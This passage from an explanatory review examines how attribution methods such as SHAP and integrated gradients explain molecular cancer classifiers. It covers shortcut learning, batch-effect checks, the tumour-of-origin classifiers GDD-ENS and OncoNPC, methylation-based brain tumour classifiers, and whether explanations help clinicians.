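With repeats, the drug rankings were hardly better than random. The gap was smaller with the weakest penalty, where the rankings found about 24 to 29 true features with repeats and 32 or 33 without. Integrated gradients may have correctly shown what the networks relied on in both cases, since a network that uses irrelevant features as identifiers does depend on them.

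Çandır and colleagues distinguish this from confounding, because no outside variable such as a hospital links the inputs to the outcome. The models can still help suggest new pairings of drugs that researchers have already tested. But MatchMaker did worse on new cell lines and poorly when both drugs were new. *SynVerse*, a separate comparison of synergy models, found none significantly better than a baseline that used only identifiers.

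A tumour classifier can't learn to identify patients in this way if each patient appears only once in the data. The risk returns when researchers test many drugs on the same tumours or take several samples from each patient. Patients did appear repeatedly in the leukaemia data that Janizek and colleagues used, which makes their separate check on the maturity of the leukaemia cells more valuable.

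### Checking for artefacts

The easiest check is to look at the raw readings of the top-ranked features in each category. This would have immediately revealed the problem with *Hepandensovirus*. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer suggest including a microbe in a model only if it has a minimum number of reads, such as 100. Raw readings are less useful for detecting the effects of purity or tissue of origin, because those effects are present before any adjustment.

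Analysts can also train a model on the suspected shortcut alone, as Kutkaite and colleagues did with tissue labels and Çandır and colleagues with identifiers. If a model given only the hospital predicts a tumour's subtype almost as well as one given 20,000 genes, the gene-based model may have learned to recognise hospitals.

An analyst can test whether the highlighted genes carry batch information by trying to predict the batch from them. Suppose four hospitals each contribute a quarter of the tumours of one subtype, so guessing the hospital is right 25% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the 50 top-ranked genes identifies the correct hospital for 85% of new samples, compared with 40% for one trained on 50 random genes of similar activity. The top-ranked genes therefore carry more information about the hospital than the random genes do. The test should stay within one subtype, because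 otherwise genes that identify a subtype will also identify the hospitals that treat it most. Even then, high accuracy suggests a batch effect but doesn't prove it, since hospitals may treat different kinds of patients.

Negative controls catch contamination more directly. *The new microbiome on the block* describes a study of tumour bacteria in which Nejman and colleagues processed more than 800 blank samples alongside the real ones, so anything found in the blanks had to come from the laboratory. TCGA has no such blanks. For gene expression, a laboratory could split one well-mixed tumour extract into several portions and process them in different batches, so any consistent difference between batches would be technical. Passing empty data through the software, as Gihawi and colleagues did with their table of zeros, is a similar control for the data processing.

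A second method of measurement can also help show whether a feature comes from the tumour or from data handling. *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance* compared estimates of bacteria in mouth tumours from TCGA with results from a laboratory method that targets a bacterial gene. Estimates from the program PathSeq had a correlation of 0.73 with the laboratory results, while those from the method in the retracted study had a correlation of −0.03.

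The most demanding check is to test the classifier on patients from hospitals that contributed no training data, then explain its predictions again. A sharp fall in accuracy suggests that the model relied on something specific to the training hospitals. Good accuracy is reassuring only if the new data do not share the artefact. If basal-like samples contain more immune cells than luminal A samples in both cohorts, a classifier that relies on immune genes will remain accurate, and the same genes will rank highest in both sets of explanations, even if the cancer cells never express them.

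## Whether an explanation helps with a single patient

Most of the checks described so far compare many samples or many models, but a doctor must decide whether to act on one prediction for one patient, perhaps with a short list of features. The molecular classifiers closest to routine use are based on DNA. Some use mutations, which many cancer centres already identify by sequencing to choose drugs, and others, mainly for brain tumours, use methylation.

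### Two classifiers for cancers of unknown origin

When doctors cannot find where a cancer began, they have fewer treatments to choose from, because regulators approve many drugs only for cancers of a particular organ. The approved drugs for the same mutation can also differ by cancer type. For a tumour of unknown origin with the *BRAF* V600E mutation, the approved US treatment is dabrafenib with trametinib, but for colorectal cancer it is encorafenib with cetuximab. Darmofal, Suman and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Model for Tumor Type Prediction using Targeted Clinical Genomic Sequencing*, found 12 tumours of unknown origin with this mutation that their classifier confidently identified as colorectal.

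The classifier GDD-ENS averages the outputs of ten neural networks. It uses 4,487 features, most of which record whether a particular alteration is present in one of 341 cancer genes. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York already gives doctors the classifier's predictions along with the sequencing results.

OncoNPC, a similar classifier from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, uses boosted decision trees. Moon, LoPiccolo and colleagues trained it on tumours from three cancer centres and included each patient's age and sex (*Utilizing Electronic Health Records (EHR) and Tumor Panel Sequencing to Demystify Prognosis*, 2023).

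| | GDD-ENS | OncoNPC |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer types | 38 | 22 |
| Result on all test tumours | 78.8% correct | F1 score of 0.784 |
| Result on confident predictions | 92.7% correct | F1 score of 0.942 |
| Share of predictions that are confident | 71.9% (score of at least 0.75) | 65.2% (score of at least 0.9) |

These figures imply that GDD-ENS was right only about 43% of the time when its confidence was low, so a doctor needs to see the confidence score as well as the predicted type. A table in *Integrating artificial intelligence into cancers of unknown primary diagnosis and treatment* lists only the higher result for each of the two classifiers, alongside overall accuracies for some other classifiers.

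All these results come from tumours of known origin. Accuracy is harder to measure in the patients who most need a prediction, because nobody knows where their cancer started. Darmofal and colleagues found 26 such patients whose doctors later identified the original tumour. GDD-ENS was right for 21 of them, including all 15 with confident predictions. That is encouraging, but a classifier that was wrong 18% of the time would still get all 15 right about one time in 20.

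### What a list of ten features leaves out

For each patient, GDD-ENS reports the three most likely cancer types with their confidence scores, and the ten most important features for the top prediction. KernelSHAP estimates the importance of each feature.

The list never includes 96 of the classifier's inputs, which count the different kinds of single-letter change in the tumour's DNA. The developers chose to leave them off because they are hard to interpret. If a patient's score for lung cancer is 0.87 above the baseline, the 96 counts might contribute 0.40, the ten listed features 0.35 and all the others 0.12. The doctor would then see less than half of the explanation and couldn't tell that the largest part was missing. Adding a line with the combined contribution of the 96 counts would solve this.

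GDD-ENS also ranks features by absolute value. The report shows whether a feature mattered because it was present or absent, but readers can't tell from a high rank alone whether the feature raised or lowered the score for the predicted cancer.

A single mutation can be encoded as several inputs. The *KRAS* variant G12C, for example, has one input for any mutation in *KRAS*, one for a mutation at a known cancer hotspot and one for that exact variant. If these inputs score 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, each ranks below a feature that scores 0.15, although together they contribute 0.33. Darmofal and colleagues combined such scores when they checked their explanations, but the ten items on a patient's report appear to be separate inputs. KernelSHAP can also switch the three inputs independently, which creates samples that have the G12C variant but no *KRAS* mutation.

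To check the explanations, the researchers added up the Shapley values over all the correct predictions for each cancer type and found known associations, such as *APC* mutations in colorectal cancer. This shows that the scores are sensible on average when the classifier is right, although the average for one type of skin cancer covers only eight tumours. The check doesn't show whether the list for one patient is faithful, or what the lists look like when the classifier is wrong.

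Knowing the features behind a surprising prediction can still help. GDD-ENS labelled two melanomas as uveal (originating in the eye), with scores of 0.91 and 0.74, although they had been recorded as a different kind of melanoma. The researchers investigated and found that both were a very rare melanoma of the central nervous system. Both had a mutation in *GNAQ* or *GNA11*, which is typical of uveal melanoma and also occurs in this rare type. A doctor who saw that mutation listed among the features behind the prediction would have a reason to reconsider the diagnosis, and a pathologist could investigate further.

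### A man with a tumour in his liver

One of the predictions that Moon and colleagues explained was for a 76-year-old man with a cancer of unknown origin, biopsied from his liver. OncoNPC gave non-small cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer, a probability of 0.98. The most important feature by far was SBS4, a pattern of DNA changes that tobacco smoke causes. The second was SBS24, a pattern linked to aflatoxin, a poison from mould, and the third was a mutation in *KRAS*. His medical records showed that he had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 60 years.

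The doctor can reasonably infer that the prediction rests mainly on smoking damage and that this damage is probably real, since it fits the patient's history. That would justify another look at the patient's lungs and further laboratory tests for lung cancer.

However, his smoking history isn't independent evidence that the cancer began in the lung. It confirms that the SBS4 reading is plausible, but the classifier already used that reading. Smoking also causes cancers of the mouth, bladder and pancreas.

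The aflatoxin pattern could mislead a doctor, because aflatoxin causes liver cancer and the biopsy came from the liver. But OncoNPC may have detected the same smoking damage twice. To score a pattern, it multiplies the pattern's weight for each of 96 kinds of DNA change by the tumour's value for that kind, and adds up the results. The tobacco and aflatoxin patterns both consist largely of changes from the DNA letter C to A, so a tumour with many such changes will score highly on both. Here is a simplified example with three kinds of change:

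| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the tumour | 80 | 10 | 10 | |
| Weights for pattern A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 66 |
| Weights for pattern B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 59 |
| Weights for pattern C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 17 |

The tumour's changes match pattern A exactly, but pattern B scores nearly as high. A doctor who saw both listed might think the patient had been exposed to two poisons.

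The *KRAS* mutation doesn't identify the organ by itself, because it occurs in several cancers, including pancreatic and bowel cancer. Its place on the list also doesn't show that a *KRAS* drug would work. To judge that, the doctor needs to know the exact variant and whether a drug is approved for it in lung cancer.

The probability of 0.98 can also mislead, because OncoNPC can only predict 22 cancer types, which account for 68% of the tumour samples at Dana-Farber. If a tumour is of another type, the prediction will be wrong, but its probability may still be high. GDD-ENS made high-confidence predictions for 471 of 1,321 tumours whose types it wasn't trained to predict, though it often predicted a cancer from the right organ system.

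There is some evidence that acting on the predictions helps patients. Moon and colleagues looked back at 158 people with cancers of unknown origin, and an oncologist judged whether each person's first treatment suited the cancer that OncoNPC predicted. Patients whose treatment matched died at about a third of the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.348). The researchers adjusted for many differences between the groups, but patients with more treatable tumours may have been more likely to receive a matching treatment. The benefit did not appear among patients with predicted lung cancer, this man's group. The researchers also cite an earlier randomised trial of 101 patients, in which choosing treatment by molecular profile did not significantly improve one-year survival.

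This evidence concerns the predictions. Moon and colleagues assessed the explanations for "face validity", meaning that the important features for each cancer made sense to experts. Alexander Gusev, the study's senior author, calls the prediction "a nudge" in an article from Dana-Farber, and it seems right to treat the list of features as a nudge too.

### Brain tumours and methylation

Classifiers have a bigger role in diagnosing brain tumours, where the World Health Organization has adopted methylation-based classification. The best-known classifier comes from Heidelberg, Germany. *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* describes an early version, a random forest that used 10,000 methylation sites. Its estimated error rate was about 1%, and pathologists relied on a result if its score was at least 0.9. According to *Methylation profiling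 in neuropathological tumors diagnosis*, the current version was trained on many thousands more tumours. Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* that it covers newly identified tumour types.

Pathologists used the DNA methylation classifier for brain tumors for years without knowing how it reached its decisions. *Explainable artificial intelligence of DNA methylation-based brain tumor diagnostics* (2025) traced those decisions to functional regions of DNA, ranging from switches that control single genes to much larger stretches. Many of these regions carry the same information, which helps explain why the classifier is so robust. A short list of sites would therefore explain one patient's result poorly, since other sites would have supported the same diagnosis.

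crossNN, a newer classifier, avoids the need for a separate explanation method. Yuan, Jugas and colleagues (2025), in *crossNN is an explainable framework for cross-platform DNA methylation-based classification of tumors*, built it with a single layer of weights, so the raw score for each tumour type is a simple sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x is 1 if a site is methylated, −1 if it is unmethylated and 0 if there is no reading for it. The brain tumour version uses 366,263 sites. In a test on 2,090 patients, it identified the correct tumour family 95.6% of the time, and 99.1% of the results above its cut-off were correct. A version for 178 tumour types from across the body was correct 87.7% of the time, and 97.8% of the time for results above the cut-off.

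Yuan and colleagues explain crossNN by its weights, which are the same for every patient. To explain one patient's result, a doctor would need each weight multiplied by that patient's reading at the site. A site with a weight of 0.02 adds 0.02 to the raw score if it is methylated and subtracts 0.02 if it is not. These contributions add up exactly to the raw score and can be calculated without sampling.

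An all-zero baseline is also easier to defend for crossNN than for a gene expression classifier, because zero in crossNN's input means "not measured". Training repeatedly hid 99.75% of the sites, leaving about 916 visible at a time. Masked samples would therefore resemble the incomplete samples crossNN was trained on, so much of the objection to masking genes in an expression classifier would not apply.

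The researchers call their models "fully explainable". Anyone can inspect the arithmetic, but one patient's score may be the sum of hundreds of thousands of small contributions. The researchers compared the largest weights with known biology and found, for instance, that genes in the Wnt signalling pathway were prominent among them for a brain tumour in which that pathway is overactive. This supports the weights for a tumour type but doesn't help a pathologist decide whether one patient's result is right.

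Withholding a classification may be more useful than explaining it. *DNA methylation profiling enables subclassification of mucinous ovarian carcinoma* trained its own version of crossNN on ovarian and other tumours, and reported results below the cut-off as "not classifiable". A doctor who receives that result knows to rely on other tests.

Understanding a classifier can nevertheless change how doctors read its results. In *A microenvironment-determined risk continuum refines subtyping in meningioma*, Maas, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied meningioma, the most common tumour that starts inside the skull in adults. They measured RNA in 44,266 cell nuclei from 26 meningiomas and found that immune cells called macrophages were scarcer in the more aggressive classes. Further analyses showed that non-tumour cells play a decisive role in the methylation classifier's results.

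If so, a patient's class may depend partly on how many immune cells were in the piece of tissue the surgeon removed. Maas and colleagues argue that meningiomas lie on a continuous scale of risk instead of in separate groups, and they developed a simple staining test to improve predictions. For a patient near the border between two classes, an explanation based on immune cells is more useful than a list of methylation sites, because a pathologist can look for the cells under a microscope.

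### The same patient, a different list

For gene expression classifiers, the explanation for a single patient can also change when the model is retrained. Sobhan and Mondal (2023), in *Evaluating SHAP's Robustness in Precision Medicine*, trained several kinds of model to recognise breast cancer subtypes, used SHAP to find the most important genes for each patient, and then repeated the whole procedure. Each patient's genes were consistent with logistic regression but differed between runs with boosted trees and a multilayer perceptron, even though the accuracy of those two models hardly changed.

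Sobhan and Mondal also examined how to filter genes and rescale their readings before training. Two common ways of rescaling made little difference to the performance of the boosted trees, but they still advise choosing the filtering and rescaling methods carefully. They recommend using SHAP with simpler models such as logistic regression, which should give more repeatable gene lists, though these can still point to gene G when gene H drives the tumour.

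Each run may have produced a new model that used different genes, so SHAP isn't necessarily at fault. A hospital would normally use one fixed model, so its doctors would see nearly the same list each time and have no sign that an equally accurate model would have highlighted other genes.

GDD-ENS reduces this kind of variation by averaging over its ten networks. Any two of these networks share eight ninths of their training tumours, so averaging helps less than it would if they were independent. The hospital could measure the remaining variation by retraining the whole ensemble several times and marking the features that appear on a patient's list every time.

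### What would have changed the answer

A doctor can't act on a counterfactual, even though it might seem more useful than a list of scores, because nobody can edit a patient's gene expression at will. For example, the classifier might have labelled the sample "normal" if 30 genes had been less active, but the doctor can't make that change, and many other sets of changes might have had the same effect.

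An explanation is more useful when it points to something the doctor can check. In GDD-ENS, the *KRAS* variant G12C supports lung cancer, while G12D, G12R and G12V more often support pancreatic cancer. Suppose a counterfactual search finds that replacing G12C with G12D would change a patient's result from lung to pancreas. The doctor then knows that the result depends on a single reading and can ask the laboratory to confirm it. The search would have to change all the inputs that describe the variant together, or it would produce a combination of inputs that no patient could have.

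Doctors can also ask how the answer would change with evidence that the classifier hasn't seen. GDD-ENS has an optional step for this, which multiplies its score for each cancer type by two probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new score ∝ old score × P(biopsy site given the type) × P(cell type given the type)

Suppose the old scores are 0.85 for bladder cancer and 0.10 for head and neck cancer, and the biopsy comes from the lung and contains squamous cells, flat cells like those in the skin. Suppose also that 20% of bladder metastases and 40% of head and neck metastases in the records were sampled from the lung, and that 5% of bladder cancers and 95% of head and neck cancers are squamous. Multiplying each score by its two percentages gives 0.0085 for bladder cancer and 0.038 for head and neck cancer, so head and neck cancer is now more than four times as likely.

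Darmofal and colleagues describe a real patient of this kind. GDD-ENS gave bladder cancer a score of 0.85, but the patient had a head and neck cancer that had spread to the lung. Adding the biopsy site and cell type, which the classifier had not used, changed the prediction to head and neck cancer with a score of 0.96. Even a perfectly accurate attribution list for the original prediction could have made the wrong diagnosis look well supported.

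This step raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.7% for the 1,518 test tumours with both kinds of information. The gain may be smaller in practice, because the researchers took the cell type from the recorded diagnosis and assumed that a pathologist could have seen it beforehand.

CUPPA, a classifier that uses a tumour's whole genome, shows the doctor whether different kinds of evidence agree. *Comprehensive genomic profiling can improve diagnostic accuracy and Mullerian cancer treatment planning* describes it as a combination of three smaller classifiers. One uses the positions of mutations along the chromosomes, another uses the kinds of DNA change, and the third uses events such as driver mutations and viral DNA. If all three predict an ovarian origin, the doctor has more reason for confidence than if one predicts it strongly and the others disagree. Their agreement is still weaker evidence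 than agreement between separate tests, because all three use the same sequencing data.

### Do doctors make better decisions?

The best test of an explanation is whether doctors who see it make better decisions, but researchers have rarely run anything close to this test. Barki, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, summarise a review of 69 studies of explainable AI for cancer, of which 83% excluded clinicians and 87% did not rigorously assess the explanations. A separate analysis of 62 studies of clinical decision support software found none that evaluated the faithfulness of explanations, clinicians' trust or ease of use in real clinical settings.

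Both reviews cover much more than molecular classifiers. Evidence from AI that reads breast X-rays is also discouraging. According to Barki and colleagues, explanations there mostly show where a suspicious area is, without giving doctors information they can act on. Researchers have proposed a 14-item checklist for judging explanations from a clinician's point of view, but its developers say it still needs testing in clinics.

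US and EU law do not prescribe a method of explanation. The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, so many tumour classifiers may not qualify. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A list of ten features might help a classifier formally meet such a requirement without improving diagnosis.

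A useful trial would give doctors real cases, some with only the prediction and others with an explanation too, and would include cases where the classifier is wrong. Measuring trust isn't enough, because an explanation can make doctors more likely to accept wrong predictions as well as correct ones. Suppose 93 of 100 confident predictions are right, and doctors accept 80% of all predictions without an explanation and 95% with one. With explanations, they would accept about 88 correct predictions instead of 74, but also nearly all of the seven wrong ones. If explanations help doctors catch errors, acceptance of those seven should fall.
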